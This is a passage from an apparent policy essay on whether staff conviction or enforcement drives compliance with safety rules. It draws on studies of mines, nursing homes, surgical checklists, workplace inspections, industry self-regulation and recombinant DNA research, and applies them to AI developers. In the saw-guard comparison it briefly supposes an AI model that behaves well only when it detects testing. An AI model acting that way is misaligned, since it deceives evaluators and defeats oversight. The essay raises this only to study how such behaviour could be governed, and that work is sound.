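
Gunningham and Sinclair thought the main difference was trust, meaning whether people believed others would deal with them honestly and keep their word. At Mines C, D and E, workers and managers deeply distrusted each other, and this affected almost every part of the safety system.

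Workers at these mines were less willing to report incidents, especially near misses, in which something goes wrong but nobody gets hurt. Some feared they would "get nailed for something", and others saw no point because they expected managers to do nothing. Internal audits showed substantially more reporting at mines A and B. Someone comparing the five mines by recorded near misses could easily have mistaken the safest for the most dangerous.

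The audits went ahead at the distrustful mines too, but middle managers admitted they left the recommendations "on the shelf". Overdue safety tasks piled up in the database. Some managers refused to enter any tasks because they thought senior management was using the system to control them. Safety observations either didn't happen or were perfunctory.

Workers sometimes ignored procedures because they resented managers telling them how to do their job, or because they thought the procedures were there to protect managers from blame. At one mine, miners had to fill in a safety card at the start of each shift and before each new job. They readily admitted that it was common to take a week's worth of cards home and fill them in before they could know what hazards they would find.

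Coal Company workers who had to use the cards said that managers gave them too little training and time, and became angry if anyone stopped work to fill one in. Even a miner who believed completely in the cards might have done the same as these workers, so distrust alone can't explain how workers used them.

Many of the people who failed to carry out the system were managers. Underground crews rarely see senior managers, so the system depends heavily on deputies, the lowest rank of management. Deputies come from the crews and work beside them all day. A deputy who stops work because of a hazard may lose friends in the crew and then get no support from his supervisor. One deputy said he had "the rug pulled" from under him this way and would not let it happen again. Several middle managers dismissed the system as paper shuffling, or saw production as their real job.

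Corporate managers at Coal Company had long let each mine handle safety in its own way, but the company's growth, the example of its competitors and new government rules then pushed them towards common standards. Many mine managers doubted that corporate management had the commitment or skill to make this work, and one planned to ignore the new standards. A corporate leader admitted that he quickly lost interest when reading charts of safety systems. The best of the company's eight mines had a safety score about twice as good as that of the worst, a gap much like the one at Minerals Inc.

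It is hard to know how much of the difference between the mines came from trust. Mines A and B improved after the company dismissed their workforces and hired people it expected to cooperate. Their better records might be due more to who was hired, or to miners' fear of losing their jobs, than to any change of mind. Managers at both mines also stopped production when they saw a hazard, which reduces accidents whatever the miners believe. Managers at the other three mines felt constant pressure to raise output. Poor safety may also cause distrust, since miners who have watched managers cut corners have good reason not to trust them.

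The scores also have problems. Audits partly measure how well a mine follows the system, so a mine that neglects the system gets a worse score even if nobody is injured. Unreported injuries make a bad mine look better. Separate rankings by five corporate managers largely matched the scores, as did later audits by the company's international headquarters. This makes a gross error in the ranking unlikely, but it doesn't show why the mines ranked differently.

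In 2009, Gunningham and Sinclair warned that surveillance and strict accountability can deepen distrust, and they credited the best mines with giving staff more discretion. But in their 2011 paper, mines A and B also enforced the database most strictly. Tasks stayed on the list until someone dealt with them, and managers had to explain overdue ones at meetings. Staff supported this even when it gave them more work. So close checking and trust can coexist, perhaps because workers could see that managers acted on their reports.

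### Nursing homes under many rules and few

Head office at Minerals Inc could have responded to the poor mines with more detailed rules. American nursing homes show some of the difficulties with that approach. Braithwaite and colleagues, whose fieldwork ran from the 1980s into the 2000s, concluded that gaming and ritualism were greater obstacles to good care than open defiance of regulators.

The home that set its residents absurdly easy goals also had blank medication sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had already signed, much as the miners filled in their safety cards early. Braithwaite and colleagues call this documentation ritualism, which means keeping the documents correct while giving poor care. They also warn that if inspectors count how many residents attend social activities, homes will wheel in residents who are asleep. One administrator told them that paper compliance was enough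 to fool most inspectors on most standards.

American regulators had tried to prevent such evasion by adding precise rules. Most states had about a thousand, and Illinois had more than 5,000 on the quality of care. Australia introduced just 31 broad standards. One required homes to use physical and other restraints "correctly and appropriately", and another required a homelike environment.

It would be natural to expect Australian inspectors to disagree more, since their standards left so much to judgement. Braithwaite and colleagues found the opposite. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

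κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two inspectors each pass 80% of homes at random. They will both pass a home 64% of the time and both fail it 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of homes by chance. If real inspectors with the same pass rate agree on 95% of homes, kappa is (0.95 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

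In Australia, agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.93 to 0.96 for a home's total score, 0.83 to 0.87 for restraints, and 0.77 to 0.89 even for the homelike environment. Agreement on the more specific American standards was extremely low.

The explanation lies in how inspectors reached their ratings. An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards one by one. Its members listed the good and bad evidence for each and went back for more if they didn't have enough. They then had to explain every rating to the home's managers.

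An American inspection team couldn't do this for a thousand rules. At best, the inspectors agreed on the main problems and looked for rules to cite, and the team leader marked the rest as met without reading them. At worst, each inspector filled in a separate part of the form with little discussion.

More rules also gave inspectors more discretion, although legislators had wanted to limit it. An inspector in Chicago said she could record the same fault as a repeat violation of a rule the home had broken before, as a violation of a minor rule with no real consequences, or as both. Her choice could depend on how hard she thought the home was trying.

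A test of new inspection methods in New York shows how this pursuit of precision can discourage good work. Two inspectors assessed the same resident's pressure sore under a protocol that required them to check only the medical chart. One also watched staff treating the resident and saw that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this extra observation as a departure from the protocol and a source of unreliability.

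Other inspectors quietly put a rule's purpose first. In one Chicago home, a man and a woman in adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which the rules prohibited. Neither could use it, and moving either of them would have caused distress. The inspector let it pass but warned the managers that a colleague might not.

Inspectors can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement does not prove that residents get good care. There is some evidence that the Australian standards caught problems that American inspectors missed. Braithwaite and colleagues judged that more than 90% of the American homes they observed between 1987 and 1991 would have failed the Australian standard on restraints. American inspectors mostly passed these homes, including some where staff had tied up or sedated half the residents. But this was the researchers' own judgment, and they plainly preferred the Australian approach.

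Australian inspectors also relied more on interviews with residents and had to give reasons for every rating, so the broad wording may not explain Australia's better results. Braithwaite and colleagues could not run randomised trials to separate these effects. The comparison mostly concerns how inspectors behaved, and it doesn't measure whether care staff under broad standards believed in them more.

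Australia's later record is also a reason not to treat broad standards as a cure. The inspection process that Braithwaite and colleagues measured ran from 1987 to 1997. More than twenty years later, inspectors found that 45 of the 72 Australian nursing homes owned by Bupa failed health and safety standards and that residents in 22 homes were at serious risk, according to The Conversation's *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*. Bupa's managers had apparently not acted despite months and years of critical reports. The regulatory system had changed by then, so these failures don't refute the earlier findings, but they show that inspectors can identify a problem correctly and still fail to get it fixed.

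### Surgical checklists

Among these cases, only hospitals have counts of deaths and injuries from before and after staff began using a particular procedure, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The checklist has 19 items and takes a few minutes. The team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that they have given any necessary antibiotics, introduce themselves by name, and count instruments and sponges.

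Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009) compares 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the major complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

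Many health authorities then told hospitals to use checklists. In 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered 101 of these hospitals and compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

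One explanation is that the Ontario hospitals didn't really use the checklist. They reported near-universal use, but Lucian Leape, an American surgeon and patient safety expert, argued in an editorial published with the study that many teams had probably only ticked the boxes. Persuading surgeons to change their routine takes time and local leadership, and a three-month comparison allows little room for either.

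Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012). The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the checklist's pre-incision section every time, but the observers saw no team complete all 13 items, and the average was 4.

Supporters of checklists can also blame poor use whenever a checklist fails. Urbach and colleagues worked from administrative records, which didn't show what happened in the operating room. Without observation from Ontario, the claim that staff there treated the checklist as a formality is plausible but unproven.

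Low statistical power, meaning too little data to detect a real effect, explains only part of the difference. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the study could easily have missed a 10% reduction, which would save many lives across a province. But deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals, and an effect that large would have shown up clearly in Ontario. For complications, the Ontario data rule out a reduction in the odds of much more than 10%, whereas Haynes and colleagues found a fall of more than a third.

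The first study may therefore have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements during the same months could account for some of the gains. Staff knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful regardless of the checklist. Its hospitals had agreed to take part and had a local team to introduce the checklist, while Ontario's hospitals were responding to a provincial requirement.

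Ontario may also have had less to gain from the checklist. Its death rate beforehand was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it, partly because Ontario's figures included many minor operations. Most of the clear improvement in survival among the eight hospitals came from the four in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1%. In the four in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

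A randomised study makes it hard to dismiss the checklist altogether. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced it in random order to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, and compared units using it with units still waiting for it. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015) reported that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but that deaths overall did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Two hospitals are a small sample, but the random order makes it less likely that unrelated improvements produced the result.

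The most likely explanation is a combination of these. The checklist probably helps when teams carry it out, though by less than the first study suggested, and requiring reports of its use doesn't ensure that they do. How much of Ontario's result came from unconvinced staff is unknown, because nobody measured their beliefs or compared those beliefs with patient outcomes.

### Why conviction is hard to isolate

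In all four settings, people produced safety records that no longer matched the work they described, and those in charge often relied on those records. Yet hardly anyone rejected the purpose of the rules. Coal miners, who have more reason than anyone to want a safe mine, doubted their managers' motives. Surgeons want their patients to survive, but a surgeon who rushes through a checklist may doubt that it helps. Nuclear engineers thought they had already made their plants safe.

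AI researchers may be harder to convince than miners. A miner has probably known someone hurt underground, but an AI researcher may think the catastrophe a rule is meant to prevent will never happen. Better relations with managers could restore a miner's confidence in a reporting system, but would not by themselves convince a researcher that the danger is real.

None of these cases shows whether believing in the rules prevents accidents apart from the conditions that usually come with belief. Managers who take safety seriously tend to win their staff's trust, but they also provide training, allow time for checks and repair what is broken. Any of these could prevent accidents among sceptical staff. Researchers also tend to study places after a disaster or a disappointing result, and people interviewed then may exaggerate how little anyone believed in the rules.

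A proper test would give comparable workplaces the same rule, enforcement and time to comply, then try to persuade staff at a randomly chosen subset. Researchers would measure belief before and after, and measure safety using data that staff don't record themselves. Economists have come close with randomly assigned workplace inspections, but those vary enforcement and don't try to change what staff believe.

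## Does enforcement work without conviction, and conviction without enforcement?

If inspections alone make workplaces safer, a regulator has little reason to care what anyone there believes. The best evidence that inspections can do this comes from Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, which randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not picked. They matched each inspected workplace with the one closest in number of employees in the same industry and region.

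Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without an inspection, so an inspection can look effective when it did nothing. Inspectors also often tell employers to keep fuller injury logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if real injuries fall. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation data, where an inspection does not change anyone's reasons for recording an injury.

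Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others and 26% lower injury costs. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period in the study. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study detected no change in employment, payroll or sales, but the sales estimate was imprecise and is compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

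This experiment shows that enforcement works without a campaign of persuasion, but not that it works without conviction. Nobody set out to win employers over, and owners got the same inspection whether or not they agreed with the regulations. However, nobody measured what employers believed. Levine mentions three ways an inspection might work: the employer fixes a fault that the inspector cited, learns something from the inspector, or becomes more aware of safety. The second and third are partly changes of mind.

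The firms were also small, with 34 employees on average and one site each. An inspector can walk round a workplace of that size in a day.

### Opinions that follow a law

Enforcement might also produce conviction. Parliament rejected several bills on compulsory seat belts in the 1970s and early 1980s before Britain required them in front seats in 1983. According to FutureLearn, an online course provider, the share of British drivers wearing a belt rose from 37% in February 1982 to 93% in February 1983, when the law came in. The jump shows that lawmakers didn't have to wait until most drivers wore belts by choice. It doesn't prove that the law convinced drivers who doubted belts, because many of the new wearers had probably always thought belts were sensible but never got into the habit.

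*Seat belts: opinion effects of law-induced use* surveyed 368 car owners in 1971 and 526 from the same population in 1976, after belt use became compulsory. On average, opinions of belts were more favourable in 1976. People who had started wearing a belt because of the law thought better of belts, but people who still refused to wear one thought worse of them than refusers had in 1971.

The biggest changes concerned discomfort and inconvenience. That makes sense, because a driver who has to wear a belt every day soon learns that it isn't very uncomfortable. He learns much less about whether it would save his life, since he will probably never have a serious crash. Five years is also long enough for manufacturers to improve their belts and for publicity campaigns to change opinions, and comparing two dates can't separate their effects from the law's.

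If the same holds for AI developers, which is only an inference, an engineer who has to run safety tests may learn that they take two days instead of the two weeks she feared, but this would not show her that the catastrophe they are meant to prevent is real. There is also a risk, as with the refusers, that a law will harden the views of people who never do what it asks. An engineer who only signs the form is closer to the refusers than to the new wearers.

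### Following rules when nobody is watching

Police can see whether a driver is wearing a seat belt, but employees follow or ignore many rules when they are alone. Psychologist Tom Tyler and management researcher Steven Blader studied why employees follow workplace rules and described the results in an article for NYU Stern, New York University's business school.

Tyler and Blader asked about three kinds of behaviour. Compliance meant following the rules in general, deference meant following them even when no one would know, and rule-breaking meant deliberately ignoring them. They then compared two explanations. The first was fear and reward, measured by whether employees expected their supervisor to notice what they did and how much the consequences would matter to them. The second was values, measured by legitimacy, which is the belief that the people in charge are entitled to make the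 rules, and by whether employees felt that the company's moral values matched their own.

Tyler and Blader's first study used questionnaires from 540 employees, from clerks to managers, at one division of a multinational bank. Values predicted rule-following better than fear and reward did. The second study covered 4,430 employees in many industries and included ratings from 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. In the employees' own reports, values were again more strongly linked to deference and to not breaking rules. But fear and reward were more strongly linked to ordinary compliance, which they had not predicted.

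Tyler's later review, *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (2005), estimates that incentives account for about 10% of the variance in behaviour between employees. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3, which is modest but not negligible. He judges the influence of values to be larger, relying on the same two studies.

The 10% doesn't measure how much good behaviour would disappear if employers stopped checking. If everyone in a bank works under the same strict compliance department, supervision hardly varies, so it can't explain why one employee follows the rules more than another. Closing the department might still change how all of them behave. This may be why the expectation of getting caught mattered in the second study, which covered many employers, but not in the first, which covered one division of one bank.

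The measures are also weak. Employees reported their own behaviour, and there is little alternative for deference, since a supervisor can't rate what someone does when nobody is looking. One of the statements used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". Someone who agrees with that will naturally say that he obeys his supervisor, so the two answers may reflect one attitude rather than a cause and its effect. And employees who follow rules for some other reason, such as a cautious temperament, may come to think well of the company that makes the rules.

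Tyler thinks employees' values depend mainly on procedural fairness, the perception that those in charge make and apply rules honestly and respectfully and give people a chance to be heard. An engineer who argues for delaying a release and loses may still think the decision was fair if the committee read her evidence and told her why it disagreed. If the committee had already made up its mind, she might feel cheated even if it agreed with her.

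Most of the support for this theory comes from studies of individuals dealing with the police and courts. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* notes that far fewer researchers have used it to explain why corporations and their employees obey the law. In *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007) extended the theory to city police, federal agents and American soldiers in Iraq. These people work in strict hierarchies but often make quick decisions far from any superior. In anonymous questionnaires, both legitimacy and moral agreement had an important influence on whether they followed the rules, and procedural fairness was central to both.

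Research engineers share that freedom from close supervision, so the finding may carry over to them. But it concerns loyalty to an organisation's rules, not conviction about their purpose. Tyler assumes that a company's leaders want employees to obey the law, and explicitly excludes leaders who encourage misconduct. If managers treat staff fairly but have written a weak safety framework, the staff may follow it faithfully. Fair treatment would then make compliance with only the letter of the rules more reliable, without making the model any safer.

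### Good intentions without penalties

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself with few penalties. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme in which members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance. The programme was one of the most ambitious of its kind, and members had a strong shared interest in winning back public trust.

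King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two predictions about the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Supporters expected members to pick up good habits, because companies copy their peers and don't want to look worse than them. Critics expected companies to take credit for joining and do little. King and Lenox found no evidence that members cut their pollution faster than chemical companies outside the programme. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong peer pressure, and that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

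Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains the difficulty through three familiar economic problems. The first is adverse selection, in which the companies that most need a better image have the most reason to join. The second is moral hazard, in which a company can relax its efforts after joining because outsiders can't easily tell whether it is keeping its promises. The third is free riding, which arises because the public blames the whole industry for one plant's accident, and competitors share the better reputation that comes from one company's spending on safety. An Australian report, *Policing Pollution* (1994), had already found similar collective action problems in Responsible Care.

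The industry defended the programme by saying it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later suggested that effective programmes of this kind depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, often use outsiders to check members, and give members somewhere to negotiate new rules.

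However, a company could join Responsible Care to protect its reputation, or because the trade association expected it to, without accepting the programme's purpose. The result shows that promises without penalties can fail, but because nobody sorted the members by belief, it can't show what happens when people who accept the purpose work without penalties.

Voluntary programmes also tend to look better than they are. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, reports that companies in its Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industry averages. But Levine points out that a company needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. If 100 companies with average safety records adopted the programme's methods, and the methods did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries after two years by luck. Only those could join, so the members would have good records and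 would seem to have improved since adopting the methods.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep promises of this sort. They looked at American industrial facilities under the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation was weakest where regulators needed it most. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' own sense of obligation but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

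Their results suggest that inspecting a company and threatening it have different effects. Close inspection seems to help companies keep their promises, while a company that promises under threat may do so only to make the threat go away. This fits the day-care study, in which a small fine seemed to displace parents' own reasons for being on time. But selection could produce the same pattern, because regulators presumably threaten the companies they trust least, and those companies might have broken their promises anyway.

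### What companies say about their reasons

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked companies how they react when a regulator punishes someone else. In the usual theory of deterrence, companies hear about a heavy penalty, decide that breaking the law is riskier than they thought, and spend more on compliance. To test this, the researchers chose eight serious cases that the Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2000. In one case, a manager in Denver received 12 months in jail after his electroplating company ignored 56 warnings over ten years. The researchers then telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at each of 233 facilities in the same industries and states.

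Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, although 89% could remember at least one fine against another company. The median respondent recalled eight fines nationwide in the past year or two, but Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed about a tenth of the real amount or less.

Even so, 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had led them to act. Most commonly they reviewed their environmental programmes, but about a third had installed new equipment. People who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted. However, respondents who saw a greater chance of being caught and fined were no more likely to have acted than the rest, which is hard to explain if fear of punishment was the main reason.

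Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of a penalty also reminds managers to check that staff are still following procedures the company already meant to follow, and reassures companies spending money on compliance that competitors who cheat will get caught. They cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along with it as long as the authorities caught the 5%.

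Respondents' opinions of the penalties fit this explanation. When interviewers told them the actual punishment in the case from their industry, 85% called it reasonable, and most of those who disagreed thought it was too lenient. Companies that saw themselves mainly as potential targets would probably have wanted lighter penalties.

These are companies' own accounts, and a compliance officer has reasons to describe his employer as conscientious. The study didn't check whether the reported changes happened or whether they reduced pollution. It also didn't directly test the reassurance theory, which would require seeing whether honest companies do less when they learn that competitors are getting away with violations.

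*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005), a companion study based on longer interviews, found that single penalties mattered much less to managers than years of inspection and enforcement. Small and medium-sized companies worried far more about enforcement than large ones did. The largest AI developers might therefore be harder to deter than the electroplating shops in these studies, and much harder than the firms in the Californian experiment.

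Fear of punishment and belief in a rule's purpose can both support compliance. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports a study that gave environmental managers hypothetical choices under the Clean Water Act. A facility's past experience of penalties and its staff's attitudes to the environment both mattered to whether it complied. The managers responded as strongly to a more likely fine as to a bigger one.

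### When an inspector can see what matters

Differences in what an inspector could see explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies. Drivers wore seat belts, which a police officer could check at a glance. Cal/OSHA inspectors could look at the equipment and working conditions that injured people. In Tyler and Blader's second study, ordinary compliance was linked more strongly to sanctions than to values, while following rules unobserved was linked more strongly to values. Responsible Care disappointed when outsiders had no good way to tell which members were keeping their word. Facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their promises more often when regulators were watching.

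None of these studies looked at AI companies, so applying this pattern to them is an inference.

A guard on a power saw is a metal cover that keeps fingers away from the blade. An inspector can see within a minute whether it is there. If it is missing, she can order the owner to fit one and check later that he has. The guard protects a worker's hand whatever the owner thinks of safety law. Somebody who hates the guard could take it off after she leaves, but keeping it on is little trouble, and she would easily notice at her next visit if it were missing.

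Suppose a rule requires an AI developer to search a new model for dangerous behaviour that nobody has foreseen. The model might, for example, behave well only when it can tell that engineers are testing it. An inspector can check that a search took place, how many hours it lasted, and whether someone wrote a report, but she can't easily check how hard the engineers tried. A good search that finds nothing leaves much the same paperwork as a lazy one. The difference may be whether an engineer who noticed one strange answer spent the next week trying to explain it.

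A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a company thinks only about money, apart from whatever value its staff place on doing the job properly. It will do the job properly if

pF + v > c

Here *p* is the chance that an inspector detects a poor job, *F* is the fine, *c* is the extra cost of a good job, and *v* is the value, in dollars, that the company's people place on a good job for its own sake. The figures below are invented. A good job costs $2 million more than a poor one, and the fine is $10 million.

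| Task | Chance of detection (p) | Expected fine (pF) | Conviction needed (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, like a saw guard | 90% | $9 million | None |
| Hard to see, like an open-ended search | 5% | $0.5 million | More than $1.5 million |

The fine is enough to get the visible task done even if nobody at the company cares. For the search, the expected fine covers only a quarter of the cost, and conviction has to make up the rest. The government could instead raise the fine to more than $40 million. But the inspector can rarely tell a poor search from a good one, so a fine that large would sometimes fall on engineers who searched carefully and missed something. As in the earlier model of audited and unaudited effort, staff might respond by producing more paperwork to protect themselves.

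Even an engineer who cares a great deal about safety may look for hazards in the wrong place, just as the nuclear engineers before Three Mile Island worked hard on large pipe breaks. A company's commitment to safety may also weaken as a competitor's release date approaches, while the fine for breaking a rule stays the same.

Inspectors can also learn to detect more. An outside team with full access to the model could run its own search for faults. If it found a serious one in three days that the company had missed in three months, that would be fairly good evidence that the company hadn't tried. Plenty of safety duties are already easier to check, like the saw guard. They include reporting incidents within 15 days, testing a model before release, and restricting access to the files that contain it. Enforcement could probably get a company full of sceptics to meet most of these.

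Enforcing the visible duties might also help with the invisible ones, through the reassurance that Thornton and colleagues describe. A manager who believes in a longer search may still refuse to allow it if she expects competitors to release their models without one. If every developer had to allow a minimum testing period, and inspectors checked the dates, she would lose less by giving her engineers that time, although the engineers would still decide how hard to look.

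## How have scientists responded to rules on their own research?

Few outsiders can judge how carefully a scientist has looked for danger in her own work, whether she builds AI models or alters viruses. Regulators of biological research have dealt with this problem for about fifty years, so their experience is the closest precedent for governing AI researchers. Unusually, this regulation began with scientists asking for restrictions on themselves.

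### The pause on gene splicing

In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford University, suggested that Janet Mertz, a graduate student, join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. Scientists call DNA joined from different sources recombinant DNA. Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971, where Robert Pollack worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. He phoned Berg, who dropped the experiment. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote for a federal bioethics commission in 1997, begins its account of the rules on recombinant DNA with this episode.

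Some scientists objected to precautions from the start. At a meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar, California, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he said that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

That year Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen began splicing genes in bacteria, and the worry spread. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg called for a moratorium on certain experiments until scientists could better assess the hazards. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. No law or grant condition required scientists to observe the moratorium, but Cook-Deegan knows of no one who broke it.

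In February 1975 Berg's committee invited 150 people to a second meeting at Asilomar. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 reporters. They agreed that scientists should build containment into an experiment's design and match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. NIH's new committee met the day the conference ended and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules.

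NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They specified what kind of laboratory each type of experiment needed and allowed scientists to use only plasmids that NIH had certified. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that can carry a gene into bacteria. The lead scientist had to supervise the staff's safety practices and report problems in writing.

The guidelines soon loosened. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a December 1978 revision which suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* reports that later versions exempted some experiments and left more of the administration to institutions. By then scientists had shown that organisms exchange genes in nature, and most had come to think an accidental disaster very unlikely. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the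 research, but none became law, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them.

### An uncertified plasmid and an outspoken sceptic

In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved pBR322, a plasmid that made cloning much easier, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Word of the approval reached the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) by phone from Miami, and then reached Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently thought approval was enough to use the plasmid. He cloned the rat insulin gene with it, and a colleague used it to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

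Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent at first. Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on February 4 that NIH had not certified the plasmid, but he did not confirm that he had the insulin gene until March 2, so the work seems to have continued for weeks after he knew. On March 19, after the head of his laboratory spoke to NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He cloned the gene again with a plasmid that NIH certified in April, and the laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the earlier attempt.

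A reporter for the journal *Science* revealed the breach in September. The Senate held hearings, and investigations by the university and NIH led to no further action. A federal judge in a later patent case questioned how thorough those investigations had been, but when Cook-Deegan wrote, the university had appealed and parts of the story were still in dispute.

Other scientists noticed how fast the Californians had worked. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. The guidelines may have slowed the Harvard group, but so may the city of Cambridge's own moratorium on such research, which lasted until early 1977.

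pBR322 turned out to be the safer plasmid. Tests in May 1977 supported its designers' claims, and NIH certified it in July. By destroying his bacteria and starting again with the certified plasmid, Ullrich had followed the text of the guidelines and taken slightly more of the risk they existed to reduce.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School is a better example of a scientist who followed the rules without believing in them. He sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines and called the dangers "imaginary". When an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, NIH put his recombinant DNA grants on hold for five months. Investigators found that his laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout, and none of the researchers they interviewed there disagreed. But Thomas had misled Harvard's biosafety committee about his grants to hurry its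 approval.

Others could see whether Thomas did much of what the guidelines required, such as using a particular kind of laboratory, so his case is weak evidence about whether a sceptic would search hard for a danger he thought imaginary.

### Why most of them complied

Scientists respected the 1974 pause even though no one could lose a grant for ignoring it. Cook-Deegan credits real worry about the hazard, followed by an understanding that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. Berg later gave a similar account, quoted in *Trust in Science*, in which scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". A scientist could therefore have supported the pause without being very frightened of the experiments.

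The lack of known violations during the pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because nobody inspected laboratories and the pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. The UCSF breach stayed out of the newspapers for longer than the entire pause, even though NIH by then had an office for overseeing the research.

Money mattered more once NIH had guidelines, because NIH made following them a condition of its grants. *Pathogen Security* describes the guidelines as governing all recombinant DNA work at institutions that receive federal funds for such work. But privately funded scientists also followed them voluntarily, which fear of losing a federal grant can't explain.

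Restrictions on research with human embryos and fetuses show the effect of funding alone more clearly. Federal regulations barred government money for research on in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, unless a national ethics board had reviewed it. The board closed in 1980, so the requirement became a ban on funding. Researchers had not written the ban, and many thought it unwise, but almost all of those with federal funding obeyed it.

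Private clinics, which were funded by fees and donations, continued the research. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct way to prevent unacceptable practices. Control over funding had led people to obey without agreeing, but only if they needed the funding.

Loosening the DNA guidelines probably also helped compliance. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken them more often if they had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful. He compares the researchers to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines. His view is plausible, though nobody can check whether scientists would have followed strict rules for decades.

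### Ethics review of research on people

American institutions that receive federal funding for research on people must have an institutional review board, a committee that approves such studies in advance. Cook-Deegan defends these boards. He writes that by the 1990s, two generations of researchers had come to regard the rules as a normal part of science, and that many left interesting experiments undone because of them. He thinks scientists accept a duty to the people in their studies more readily than a precaution against a speculative hazard. He concedes that some unethical studies still went ahead, as a federal committee on radiation experiments found.

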